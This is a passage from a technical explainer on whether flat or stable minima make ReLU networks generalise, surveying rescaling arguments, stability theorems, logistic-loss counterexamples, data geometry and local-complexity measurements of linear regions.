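with v and w positive, and suppose it exactly fits one training point at x = 1. The gradient of the output is v with respect to w, and w with respect to v, so the sharpness is v² + w². At w = v = 1 this is 2. At w = 10 and v = 0.1 it is 100.01. Both networks compute relu(x). They have the same two regions, with the boundary at zero, and the same slope in each.

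So neither the regions nor the slopes determine the sharpness. In its contributions list, the 2017 paper states one assumption for its results, that all inputs have the same length. A single training input always satisfies this, so the equivalence fails even under that assumption.

In this network, a flat minimum still implies a small slope at the training point, x = 1. The slope there is |v·w|, and the sharpness, v² + w², is never less than 2·|v·w|, so the slope is at most half the sharpness. The converse does not hold, since a sharp minimum may also compute a function with a small slope.

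### Measures that allow for rescaling

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to compare networks only after rescaling each to make it as flat as possible. For the single unit, the lowest sharpness that rescaling can reach is 2·|v·w|, when v and w are equal in size. This minimum depends only on the slope of the function. In the two-unit network, with its one training point at (0.9, 0.9), the best rescaling lowers the sharpness from 8.94 to 8.42, so the original weights were already close to balanced.

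With more units, networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness even after each is rescaled to minimise it, because rescaling is only one of the ways in which different weights can give the same function. For example, the network relu(x) + 10·relu(x) − 10·relu(x) computes relu(x), because its last two units cancel, but its sharpness at x = 1 is at least 42 under every rescaling, compared with 2 for a single unit.

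Petzka and colleagues' *Relative Flatness and Generalization* instead weights the curvature by the size of the weights. For a chosen layer, we multiply the inner product of each pair of units' incoming weight vectors by the trace of the Hessian block for that pair, and sum over all pairs. If we rescale a unit by 10, the inner products involving it grow by the same factor as the traces shrink, so the measure stays the same. For the single unit above, the measure is w²·v², which equals 1 at both settings. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

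For the first layer, with squared loss and zero training error, relative flatness has a direct interpretation in input space. Substituting g·xᵀ for the weight gradient turns the whole sum into

(1/n)·Σ ‖xᵢ‖²·‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖².

This is the average squared slope at the training inputs, weighted by their squared lengths. In the two-unit network it is 1.62 × 10 = 16.2 both before and after rescaling. Curvature and input slope are now related by an equality, rather than the inequality that held for ordinary sharpness.

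For a later layer, the same calculation gives the slope with respect to that layer's inputs, which are the outputs of earlier units. Rescaling the layer's own units doesn't change the measure, but rescaling the earlier units by different factors can, because it changes the lengths of the layer's inputs. Even in the first layer, the identity applies only to the training points, so the spike network has a relative flatness of zero.

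### Why gradient descent avoids sharp minima

Although rescaling does not change the function, it does change how gradient descent behaves. Near a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − η·λ, where λ is now the eigenvalue for that direction. The distance does not grow as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means

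λ ≤ 2/η.

A minimum is stable if its largest eigenvalue meets this condition. If not, almost any small displacement grows, and gradient descent moves away.

With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. The single-unit network with w = v = 1 has a sharpness of 2, and each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along the sharpest direction by 0.8. With w = 10 and v = 0.1 the factor is about −9, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands about nine times as far away on the other side. Gradient descent can settle at the first set of weights but not at the second, although both compute relu(x).

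Some functions have no stable weights. If the target at x = 1 is 12, then v·w must be 12 and the sharpness is at least 24, above the threshold of 20 for a step size of 0.1. Gradient descent with that step size therefore cannot settle at any weights that fit the target. In general, for step size η, the single unit can have a stable fit at x = 1 only if its slope is at most 1/η.

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, sharpness often rises to about the threshold of 2/η, then hovers just above it while the loss continues to fall, though not at every step. They named this regime the edge of stability. The step size η at the end of training matters most for the final minimum, because a schedule that cuts η by a factor of 100 raises the threshold by the same factor.

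Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, imposes a stricter condition. Suppose a network has one adjustable weight and fits all its data, and let aᵢ be the squared weight gradient at example i. Ordinary gradient descent is stable if the average of aᵢ is at most 2/η. SGD with one example per step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η·aᵢ for a randomly chosen i. The average squared distance stays bounded only if

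average of aᵢ² ≤ (2/η)·(average of aᵢ).

If two examples have a = 0 and a = 3, and η = 1, the average of a is 1.5. This is below 2/η = 2, so ordinary gradient descent stays at the minimum. The average of a² is 4.5, which is above 2 × 1.5 = 3, so SGD leaves it. SGD is therefore less stable than gradient descent at minima where a few examples have very large gradients.

Ma and Ying develop this idea for full networks. They show that linear stability constrains high-order moments of the gradient noise, and they use the first-layer identity to turn those constraints into a bound on Sobolev seminorms of the learned function. These seminorms are here averages of powers of the function's slope, and higher powers give more weight to the places where it is steepest.

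### With one input, stability limits bending

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry turned stability into a statement about the whole function in their 2021 paper *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*. Their theorem covers networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss to zero training error. If the minimum is stable for step size η, then

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

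The second derivative of f is zero except at the knots between its affine pieces, where integrating |f″| gives the size of the change in slope. The left-hand side is therefore the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the value of g at its knot.

The value of g at a position t is the smaller of two numbers, one for each side of t. Each number is q²·d·√(1 + m²), where q is the share of the training inputs on that side, m is their mean and d is their mean distance from t.

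The proof uses the same inequality as the single-unit example:

1. At zero training error, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average weight gradient, because an average of outer products is never smaller than the outer product of the average.
2. The output bias contributes 1 to that squared length.
3. A hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v contributes v²·q²·(1 + m²) through its incoming weight and bias, and w²·q²·d² through its outgoing weight. Here q, m and d refer to the training inputs at which the unit is on.
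4. The sum of two squares is at least twice the product of their roots, so the unit contributes at least 2·|v·w|·q²·d·√(1 + m²). The factor |v·w| is the change in slope at the unit's knot.
5. Adding up the units shows that the sharpness is at least 1 plus twice the integral. At a stable minimum it is also at most 2/η, which gives the theorem.

The bound must use the smaller side because the function alone does not determine on which side of its knot a unit is active. The argument uses gradient descent only in the last step. Any minimum with zero training error and sharpness λ satisfies the same bound with (λ − 1)/2 on the right, however training reached it.

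Suppose many training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the step size is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 9.5. The table gives the largest slope change the theorem would allow at a single knot if the function bent nowhere else.

| Position of the knot | Weight g | Largest slope change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.0195 | 486 |
| 0.9 | 0.000172 | about 55,000 |
| 1 or beyond | 0 | no limit |

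The weight is zero at and beyond the outermost training inputs, because one side of the knot then contains no data. Stability therefore does not limit how sharply the function bends there and guarantees nothing about extrapolation. The weight is already very small near the ends of the data. In a gap in the middle of the data, it is nonzero because there are training inputs on both sides. The theorem can therefore constrain the function at places between training points where the first-layer bound cannot.

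The theorem limits the total amount of bending but not the number of regions. A thousand knots close to zero, each changing the slope by 0.068, add about as much to the integral as one knot there that changes it by 68. A stable minimum can therefore have many regions, provided that neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The integral is also unaffected by any overall tilt, since a straight line has no knots however steep it is.

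### With several inputs, the limit weakens

Nacson and colleagues extended the theorem to several inputs in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023). The Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinate axes, replaces f″. With one hidden layer, the slope changes by the same amount all along a unit's hyperplane, and these changes appear in the Laplacian. Stability again limits their weighted total, and the limit tightens as the step size grows, so larger steps lead to smoother functions.

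The weight of a hyperplane depends on how it divides the training points, and the weight is zero if they all lie on one side. In one dimension, a knot with only one training point on one side must be near an end of the data. In hundreds of dimensions, a hyperplane can often separate almost any one training point from all the others. A unit that is on at only one of n training points adds only 1/n of its squared gradient to the curvature. If its distance and length factors are about 1, it can change the slope by up to roughly n/η and remain stable, which is 10,000 for 1,000 examples and a step size of 0.1. A stable network can therefore bend very sharply near individual training points.

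Stability nevertheless excludes some functions altogether. Networks with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, but Nacson and colleagues proved that this fails if the networks must be stable for some fixed step size. The limit of any convergent sequence of stable networks also satisfies the stability condition, and they found a function that violates the condition for every positive step size. Stable networks with one hidden layer therefore cannot approximate that function arbitrarily well. They can approximate any sufficiently smooth function, where the smoothness requirement involves higher derivatives.

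A network with two hidden layers can represent the excluded function at a stable minimum because its second layer can contain a unit that is on only between the training points. The last unit of the spike network is one example, and it can bend the function there without adding any curvature to the loss.

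## When flat minima provably generalise and when they do not

To turn a limit on how much a function bends into a limit on its test error, we need assumptions about where the inputs come from and how noisy the labels are. Yu-Xiang Wang of UC San Diego and several co-authors have done this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They call any setting of the weights with sharpness of at most 2/η a stable solution, even if it is not a minimum, and ask whether every stable solution generalises. The answer depends on the number of inputs, the loss function and the shape of the data.

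### One input and squared loss

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, assume that each label is the value of a true function f0 plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The network has one input and any number of hidden units. Since it may not fit the labels exactly, they first extend the weighted bound on slope changes to networks with a training loss L above zero. If the inputs lie between −B and B, with B at least 1, every stable solution satisfies

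∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + B·√(2L).

The weight g is the same as before. The new term comes from the part of the Hessian that contains the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. This part is zero when the network fits the training data exactly. With one hidden layer, it can lower the sharpness by at most 2B times the root-mean-square training error.

The bound prevents gradient descent from settling at an exact fit to noisy labels unless the step size is very small. Suppose the true function is zero and the n inputs are equally spaced. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance proportional to 1/n, so a function that passes through all of them has to zigzag, and its slope changes by about σn at each input. Over n inputs, these changes add up to about σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the weighted total grows at this rate for every function that fits the labels exactly.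 Gradient descent can therefore settle at an exact fit only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many units the network has.

With 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.5, joining the labels with straight lines gives a weighted total of about 175 on average, so a stable exact fit needs a step size below about 0.006. With 1,000 inputs the total is about 17,800 and the step size must be below about 0.00006.

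A network can avoid copying the noise exactly and still predict badly, so two further theorems bound the error itself. Both apply to an interval strictly inside the range of the data, where g stays above some positive constant. For evenly distributed inputs and large n, the middle two thirds of the range is such an interval. Stability bounds the total slope change there by a constant, so the network could have learned relatively few substantially different functions. Approximating all of them to within ε takes a list of functions, and the logarithm of the list's length grows like ε^(−1/2). A standard concentration inequality bounds the generalisation gap for every function on the list by about ε^(−1/4)·n^(−1/2), and the approximation adds about ε. The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−2/5), so the gap is at most about n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors.

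The other theorem shows that, at the training inputs in the interval, the mean squared difference between the network and the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5), where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 6.3. No method can guarantee a better exponent for functions whose total slope change is bounded, and kernel ridge regression, a standard alternative to neural networks, provably does worse.

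This theorem also assumes that the true function f0 bends only a limited amount, that the weights stay bounded, and that the network's training error in the interval is no higher than that of f0. Qiao and colleagues call a network that meets the last condition "optimized". They do not prove that training produces one, though all their trained networks seemed to meet the condition after a small number of steps. The condition also limits how large a step size is useful, because larger steps tighten the bound but eventually the stable functions cannot bend enough to follow f0.

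In the simulation, a network with 100 hidden units learned a tent-shaped function from 30 equally spaced points between −0.5 and 0.5, with σ = 0.5. A step size of 0.4 gave a simple fit with few knots, while 0.01 gave a complicated one that followed the noise. The error against the true function fell and then rose as the step size increased. This agrees with the theory, because the estimate used above puts the largest step size for an exact fit to such data at about 0.07. With large steps, most of the knots lay outside the range of the data, where g is zero.

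### Many inputs and squared loss

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, keep the squared loss but draw the inputs uniformly from the unit ball in d dimensions. Each hidden unit switches across a hyperplane at distance t from the centre, and its slope change is weighted by (1 − t)^(d+2), up to constants. At t = 0.5, this factor is 0.125 for d = 1, about 0.0005 for d = 9 and about 0.0000005 for d = 19.

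As the number of inputs grows, more of the data lies near the surface of the ball. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the ball's volume with one input, 61% with nine and 86% with nineteen. So in high dimensions, flatness constrains the function least where most of the data lies.

Every stable solution still generalises eventually. Liang and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also proved a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) on the gap in the worst case. With more than one input, the same lower bound holds for the mean squared error of any learning method, if all we know about the true function is that its weighted total of slope changes is bounded. To see the cost, we can set each rate equal to 0.1 and ignore the constants:

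| Inputs | Samples needed according to the lower bound | Samples that the upper bound requires | Samples required with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10^5 | 10^20 | 10^4 |
| 19 | 10^10 | 10^40 | 10^4 |

The true requirement for stable solutions is somewhere between the first two figures in each row. The range is very wide, but even its lower end grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The last column uses a known rate of about n^(−1/4) for networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay.

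To prove the upper bound, Liang and colleagues split the ball into a thin outer shell of thickness ε and a smaller ball inside it. The shell contains a share of the data roughly proportional to ε, so it contributes little to the gap, and the proof needs almost no information about the function there. In the inner ball, the weight is at least ε^(d+2), so the unweighted total of slope changes is at most the weighted total divided by ε^(d+2), and existing theorems then bound the gap. A thinner shell contains less data but weakens the bound inside, and choosing ε to balance these two effects gives the rate above.

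The lower bound comes from a family of functions that are hard to tell apart:

1. Pack the surface of the ball with separate caps of depth ε². There is room for about ε^(−(d−1)) of them.
2. Give each cap one unit that is on only there and reaches a height of 1. Its slope must be about 1/ε², but its weight is only about ε^(2d+4), so it adds about ε^(2d+2) to the weighted total.
3. Choose a plus or minus sign for each cap. All the units together add only about ε^(d+3), so every choice of signs satisfies the constraint.
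4. Choose ε so that each cap contains about one training point. One noisy label does not reliably reveal the sign, so any method gets many caps wrong.

The caps fill a fraction of about ε² of the ball. With noise of standard deviation 1, step 4 requires n·ε^(d+1) to be about 1, so the error is of order n^(−2/(d+1)).

Even with a single input variable, the n^(−4/5) rate holds only strictly inside the data's range. Liang and colleagues proved that over the whole range, including the edges, no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/2) for this class of functions.

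### Neural shattering

In networks trained with large steps, Liang and colleagues found units much like those in the proof, a pattern they call neural shattering. These units have large weights but are on at very few training points, so their boundaries cut the data into small pieces that the network can fit separately. They add little to sharpness because the factor multiplying each slope change includes the square of the share of points at which the unit is on. Reducing that share from 50% to 1% therefore allows a slope change 2,500 times as large, before counting the effect of the points' distance from the boundary.

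In the main simulation, a network with 2,048 hidden units learned a linear function of ten inputs from 512 examples, with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around the threshold of 2.2, and the typical unit was on for at most 10% of the examples. The mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the true function at the training inputs was about 1.105. Copying every noisy label exactly would give about 1, so the network had learned almost all of the noise despite being stable.

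With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all the units stayed active and the error was about 0.055. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because the step size changed too. The second network was also only modestly successful, since a network that output zero everywhere would have an error of about 0.083. The simulation does show that a large step size failed to prevent overfitting with only ten inputs.

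A second set of simulations varied the number of inputs from one to five and the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512. Without weight decay, the error with five inputs fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data reduced it by only about a fifth. With weight decay and smaller steps, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so ten times as much data reduced it by at least two thirds. In a related run with five inputs, large steps gave worse results than small ones.

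### What weight decay limits and flatness does not

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. A unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v contributes at least 2·|v|·‖w‖ to that sum, which is twice the slope change across its boundary. Weight decay therefore limits the plain sum of slope changes, whereas stability limits a sum to which changes near the edge of the data contribute almost nothing. For example, a steep unit that fires on only one example adds a lot to the weight decay penalty but very little to the sum that stability limits.

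*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) compares two networks on a simple task. Every input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One network memorises the data with a separate unit for each training example and outputs zero on all other inputs. The other has one unit for each of the four combinations of the first two values, so it is correct on every input. At each training example, each network has exactly one unit on, and the gradient of the output has the same length in both. The two Hessians therefore have the same trace.

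With 20 inputs, 100 training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the trace is 22 for both networks, but the sum of squared weights and biases is 38,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the correct one. If we measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace, the memorising network is flatter than the correct one. Its sharpness is 0.22, because its examples use separate weights and their gradients do not overlap. In the correct network, at least a quarter of the examples share a unit, which makes the sharpness at least 1.

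Harwani also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. Weight decay alone reliably got the networks to generalise. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, did not do so reliably on its own, although it produced much flatter solutions. Networks trained with both methods generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs needed with weight decay alone, so flatness may speed up generalisation even though it cannot reliably cause it.

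### Logistic loss

Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a network output f(x), it is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). The sign of the output gives the predicted label, and its size gives the confidence. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that the first theorem's guarantee against fitting noise does not hold for this loss, even with one input variable.

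They take n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with any labels at all, including random ones. Some network with one hidden layer outputs γ wherever the label is +1 and −γ wherever it is −1, with nearly straight lines in between. Its sharpness is at most of order

(n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ).

To see where this comes from, suppose the labels alternate. The slope between neighbouring inputs is then about nγ in size. If each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, their squares are also of order nγ, and about n such units give squared weight gradients of order n²γ. Logistic loss multiplies these by the factor p(1 − p) from the previous section, where p is the probability given to the correct label, and this is about e^(−γ) when γ is large. The errors shrink at the same rate, which accounts for the 1 in the bracket. The bound takes these values if we ignore its constant:

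| Output size γ | Probability given to the wrong label | Bound with 100 examples | Bound with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 340 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.5 | 450 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Doubling γ from 5 to 10 makes the function twice as steep but lowers the bound by a factor of about 75. With squared loss, exact fits to noisy labels get sharper in proportion to n². With logistic loss, we can make these fits as flat as we like by raising the confidence. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument shows that good solutions can be sharp, but Qiao and Wang's theorem is a stronger objection to the idea that flatness ensures generalisation, because it shows that bad solutions can be arbitrarily flat.

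Gradient descent can reach such a solution. In one run, Qiao and Wang trained a network with 20 hidden units on ten points whose labels were coin flips, using a step size of 1. After 100,000 steps, the training loss was close to zero and the network had heavily overfitted. The sharpness fell towards zero instead of hovering around the threshold of 2.

This did not happen in their main simulations, which used 80, 160 or 400 points and random initial weights. Training with large steps of 0.8 or 1 produced simple functions whose test loss approached the best possible value as the number of points grew, while steps of 0.01 led to overfitting. The overfitted flat solutions still exist for larger data sets. When Qiao and Wang initialised networks to fit the noisy labels of 80 points confidently, gradient descent slowly made the networks' outputs even more confident.

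### Why uncertain predictions restore the guarantee

Flatness should still limit bending where the network is not confident, because p(1 − p) is small only where it is confident. Qiao and Wang choose a threshold γ and call a training point uncertain if the output there is between −γ and γ. They prove a weighted bound on slope changes like the one for squared loss, but compute the weight from the uncertain points alone. The bound limits bending between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points. Its right-hand side is inversely proportional to both the share of points that are uncertain and p(1 − p) at the threshold. Raising γ from 1 to 10 to include very confident points can therefore make the bound thousands of times weaker.

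This alone cannot rule out the overfitted solutions. If every output is 20 or −20, the network is not uncertain at any point for any useful threshold, so the theorem gives no limit. Qiao and Wang therefore also assume that the network's test loss approaches the true function's as the data set grows, however slowly. The points where the network is uncertain must then nearly match those where the true probabilities are uncertain, so the bound applies to a region that no longer depends on what the network learned. In that region, the excess test loss is at most of order n^(−2/5) if the network's training loss there is no higher than the true function's.

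So the positive theorem assumes some generalisation and shows that flatness gives a faster rate. Small weights can provide the generalisation it assumes. If the outputs stay bounded, a separate theorem bounds the generalisation gap by a quantity of order (‖θ‖/n)^(2/5), where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all weights and biases and n is the size of the data set. This bound goes to zero if the weights grow slowly enough with n. The main simulations were also a favourable case for the theory, because the true probability of a +1 label was always between 27% and 73%, so the label was uncertain throughout the range.

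### The geometry of the data

The exponential penalty for high input dimension depends on the data filling a ball. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) uses half-space depth to explain when networks generalise better or worse on other data sets. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. If a unit bends the function at a point of depth 0.2, its boundary passes through that point, so the unit is active on at least 20% of the data. Stability therefore limits bending at deep points but has little effect at shallow ones.

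On the surface of a sphere every point is shallow, because a hyperplane can separate any one training point from all the others. For n distinct inputs on the unit sphere in two or more dimensions, and any labels of size at most D, they proved that a network with at most n hidden units can fit the labels exactly with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, this bound is 1.003. Gradient descent could remain at this solution with any step size up to about 1.99, so stability does not prevent the network from fitting noise.

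If the data instead lies on a few flat subspaces of dimension m, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m but not on the number of inputs. For data on lines this is n^(−1/6), so reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 10^6 examples, again ignoring constants. In a simulation with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, the error against the true function was 1.02 for data on a sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. Most units trained on the sphere were on for less than 10% of the examples, while many of those trained on the lines were on for 10% to 40%.

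Real images do not lie exactly on subspaces, but approximate structure seems to help. Liang and colleagues gave noisy labels from a known function to 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but it had still not fitted the noise on the images after tens of thousands of steps. Its errors on the images were larger at shallow points, as the theory predicts.

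The architecture can also change the relevant geometry. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple convolutional network in which each hidden unit sees only small patches of the input and applies the same weights to every patch. Stability then depends on how easily a hyperplane can separate a few patches from the rest. When inputs lie on a high-dimensional unit sphere, any small group of their coordinates usually has a small norm, so the patches cluster around zero instead of lying on a sphere. For such data, the bound on the generalisation gap is close to n^(−1/6), while a fully connected network has no guarantee.

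Small patches alone do not guarantee generalisation. The same paper proves that if a hyperplane can isolate individual patches, a stable network can again fit arbitrary labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the patches were concentrated and hard to isolate, which may partly explain why convolutional networks generalise well on images.

A stronger condition than stability, near-minimal flatness, can also guarantee generalisation. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies networks that fit the training data exactly and measures their flatness by the trace of the Hessian. It assumes Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space, and as many training examples as input dimensions. If the label noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well, every such network whose trace is within a constant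 factor of the minimum generalises. One natural class of bad ReLU networks, whose hidden units point in the wrong directions, has a trace at least about √n times the minimum under every rescaling, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that factor is about 100.

This doesn't contradict Harwani's example, where the memorising network is as flat as the correct one. Those inputs are the corners of a cube, which all lie on a sphere, so a hyperplane can separate any corner from the others. Vardhan and colleagues note that earlier counterexamples relied on similar discrete data. Their theorem also gives little assurance that ordinarily trained networks generalise, because stability only keeps the largest eigenvalue below a threshold and does not lead gradient descent to the smallest possible trace.

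### Depth and training

All these theorems cover networks with one hidden layer. The claim that every stable solution generalises is false with two hidden layers, even for one-dimensional inputs and squared loss. The spike network from the previous section has zero sharpness however tall its spike is, and a wider first layer can put a similar spike between every pair of neighbouring training inputs. If all the labels are zero, such a network fits them exactly, yet its output can be arbitrarily large across half of the range between the training inputs, however much data there is.

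Gradient descent may never find such a network, but a theorem that covers deep networks would have to exclude it with something other than sharpness, such as the size of the weights or the path that training takes. The geometry of deep networks is also harder to describe, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which change during training. Attention, normalisation and residual connections all affect these outputs. Normalisation is a particular concern because it often moves data towards a sphere, where the guarantees for fully connected networks fail. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues suggest that normalisation may speed up training for the same reason, by making the data easier to cut into small pieces.

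The theorems also do not establish whether training reaches a solution that satisfies their assumptions. They cover all weights below the sharpness threshold, so a positive result applies to any run of gradient descent that ends there. A negative result shows only that some of these weights are bad solutions. Whether a run finds a bad solution can depend on the initial weights and the amount of data, as the logistic simulations with 10 and 80 points illustrate. The 2/η threshold is specific to plain gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam, which most large models use, have different stability conditions.

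## What region measurements in trained networks show

Counting every region of a trained image classifier is infeasible, so many researchers instead measure local complexity, the density of region boundaries near chosen inputs.

### Estimating local complexity with a small frame

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, surround an input with a small cross-shaped frame of points:

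1. Choose a radius r and P random directions at right angles to one another. The frame's 2P corners lie at distance r from the input, forwards and backwards along each direction.
2. Compute every first-layer unit's pre-activation at every corner, and count the units whose sign differs between corners.
3. Pass the corners through the layer, treat the results as a new frame, and repeat the count for the next layer.

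An affine function over a solid shape takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so in the first layer the count is exactly the number of boundaries that cut the shape spanned by the frame.

In the two-unit network, a frame centred at (0.9, 0.9) has its directions along the axes. For r = 0.5, unit B's pre-activation is −0.1 at the corner (0.4, 0.9) and positive at the other three, while unit A's is positive at all four, so the count is one. For r = 0.1, the count is zero. The frame can miss a boundary that a ball of the same radius would touch. For example, B's boundary is 0.40 from the centre, but this frame reaches it only when r exceeds 0.45.

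The count misses boundaries much more often when the network has many inputs. Humayun and colleagues mostly used 25 directions and a radius of 0.005. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, a randomly oriented boundary usually cuts such a frame only if its distance from the centre is less than about 8% of the radius. Changes in the count during training are therefore more informative than its absolute value. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect the count, because it never changes the sign of a pre-activation.

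From the second layer on, the estimate can also miss a boundary because earlier units may bend the frame, letting the boundary enter and leave between the corners. In the spike network from the section on flat minima, the last unit is on only between 0.25 and 0.75. A frame around 0.5 with radius 0.4 has its corners at 0.1 and 0.9, where that unit is off, so the estimate misses both switches. With a frame around 0.25 with radius 0.1, the estimate detects the switch at 0.25.

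To find a safe radius for the frames, Humayun and colleagues measured how much a convolutional network distorted frames around 1,000 CIFAR10 images. For large frames, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth. At a radius of 0.014 or less, it stayed small, and the same held for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They also compared the estimate with exact region counts at 20 points during the training of a small MNIST network, and the two followed similar curves.

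### Boundaries move away from the data late in training

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity around training images, test images and random points during very long training runs. Near the data, local complexity usually fell soon after initialisation, rose until the network fitted the training set, and then fell again. The initial fall depended on the starting weights and disappeared when those weights were much larger.

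During the later fall, the networks became more robust to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues made them from test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image along the gradient of the loss while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, accuracy on the altered images began to rise after about 10^4 training steps and almost equalled ordinary test accuracy by 2×10^5 steps.

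They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They found the same delay in convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare. The language model uses smooth GeLU units, so it has no exact linear regions and local complexity applies to it only by analogy.

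Local complexity also fell around random points, so the region boundaries must have moved somewhere the frames did not sample. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the exact partition on planes through three training images. In a four-layer MNIST network, the region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and left large regions around the images. They call this region migration. In a similar network late in training, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

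### Does migration explain generalisation or robustness?

The paper attributes grokking and delayed robustness to region migration. Its main evidence is that local complexity always began its later fall before the delayed improvement. But something else that changes late in training could cause both the fall and the improvement. Humayun and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

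Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more correctly labelled data all made delayed robustness appear earlier, while more randomly labelled data made it appear later. Each of these changes affects far more than where the region boundaries lie. A test of the causal claim would have to move the boundaries while changing as little else as possible, and then measure robustness.

Low local complexity near the data is neither necessary nor sufficient for low test error, which counts against it as an explanation of ordinary generalisation. In the CIFAR10 ResNet18, migration began only after test accuracy had levelled off. In convolutional networks, test accuracy peaked while local complexity was still rising. Networks trained on random labels also went through migration, though later, and they had learned nothing that could help with new images.

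The link with robustness is more plausible. If no region boundary lies within distance R of an image, the network is a single affine function within that distance. An attack that stays within R can succeed only if the class predicted by this function changes there. That depends on the function's slope and the gap between the class scores, so a large region alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

The frames are also tiny compared with the distance an attack can move an image. With ε = 0.03, the smallest limit tested, PGD can move a CIFAR10 image by up to 0.03·√3072 = 1.66, which is over 300 times the frame's radius of 0.005. The SplineCam pictures cover larger distances, but only on a few planes. PGD may also fail simply because the gradients near the image have become too small to follow. To check this, Humayun and colleagues used a stronger collection of attacks, AutoAttack, in a grokking experiment,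 and robustness to it also rose.

Batch normalisation is the main exception to the "always" in the title. For each unit, it subtracts the average pre-activation over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned shift, the unit's boundary passes through the middle of the batch, which is as close to the examples as it can get without rotating. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR10 convolutional network, local complexity was higher throughout and delayed robustness did not appear. In a batch-normalised ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet photograph collection, local complexity kept rising.

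This exception fits the proposed mechanism, since boundaries that stay near the data go together with a lack of robustness. However, it is not a clean test, because batch normalisation also changes the scale of the weights and the course of training. The exception also limits how widely the finding applies, since Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments but note that almost all modern high-performing networks use it.

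### A definition that allows theorems

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, developed a theory to explain some of these observations. With fixed weights, a boundary has no thickness, so the boundary density is zero at almost every input. They therefore add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs each boundary into a band. The density at x is then the expected area of boundary inside a very small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. Local complexity (LC) is the average of this density over the data distribution.

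They prove that

LC = Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖·ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))·aᵢ(x)],

where the sum runs over the hidden units and the average is over the data and the noise. Here zᵢ(x) is the weighted sum entering unit i, without its bias, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the unit switches. The factor aᵢ(x) is 1 if a path of active units connects unit i to the output, and 0 otherwise.

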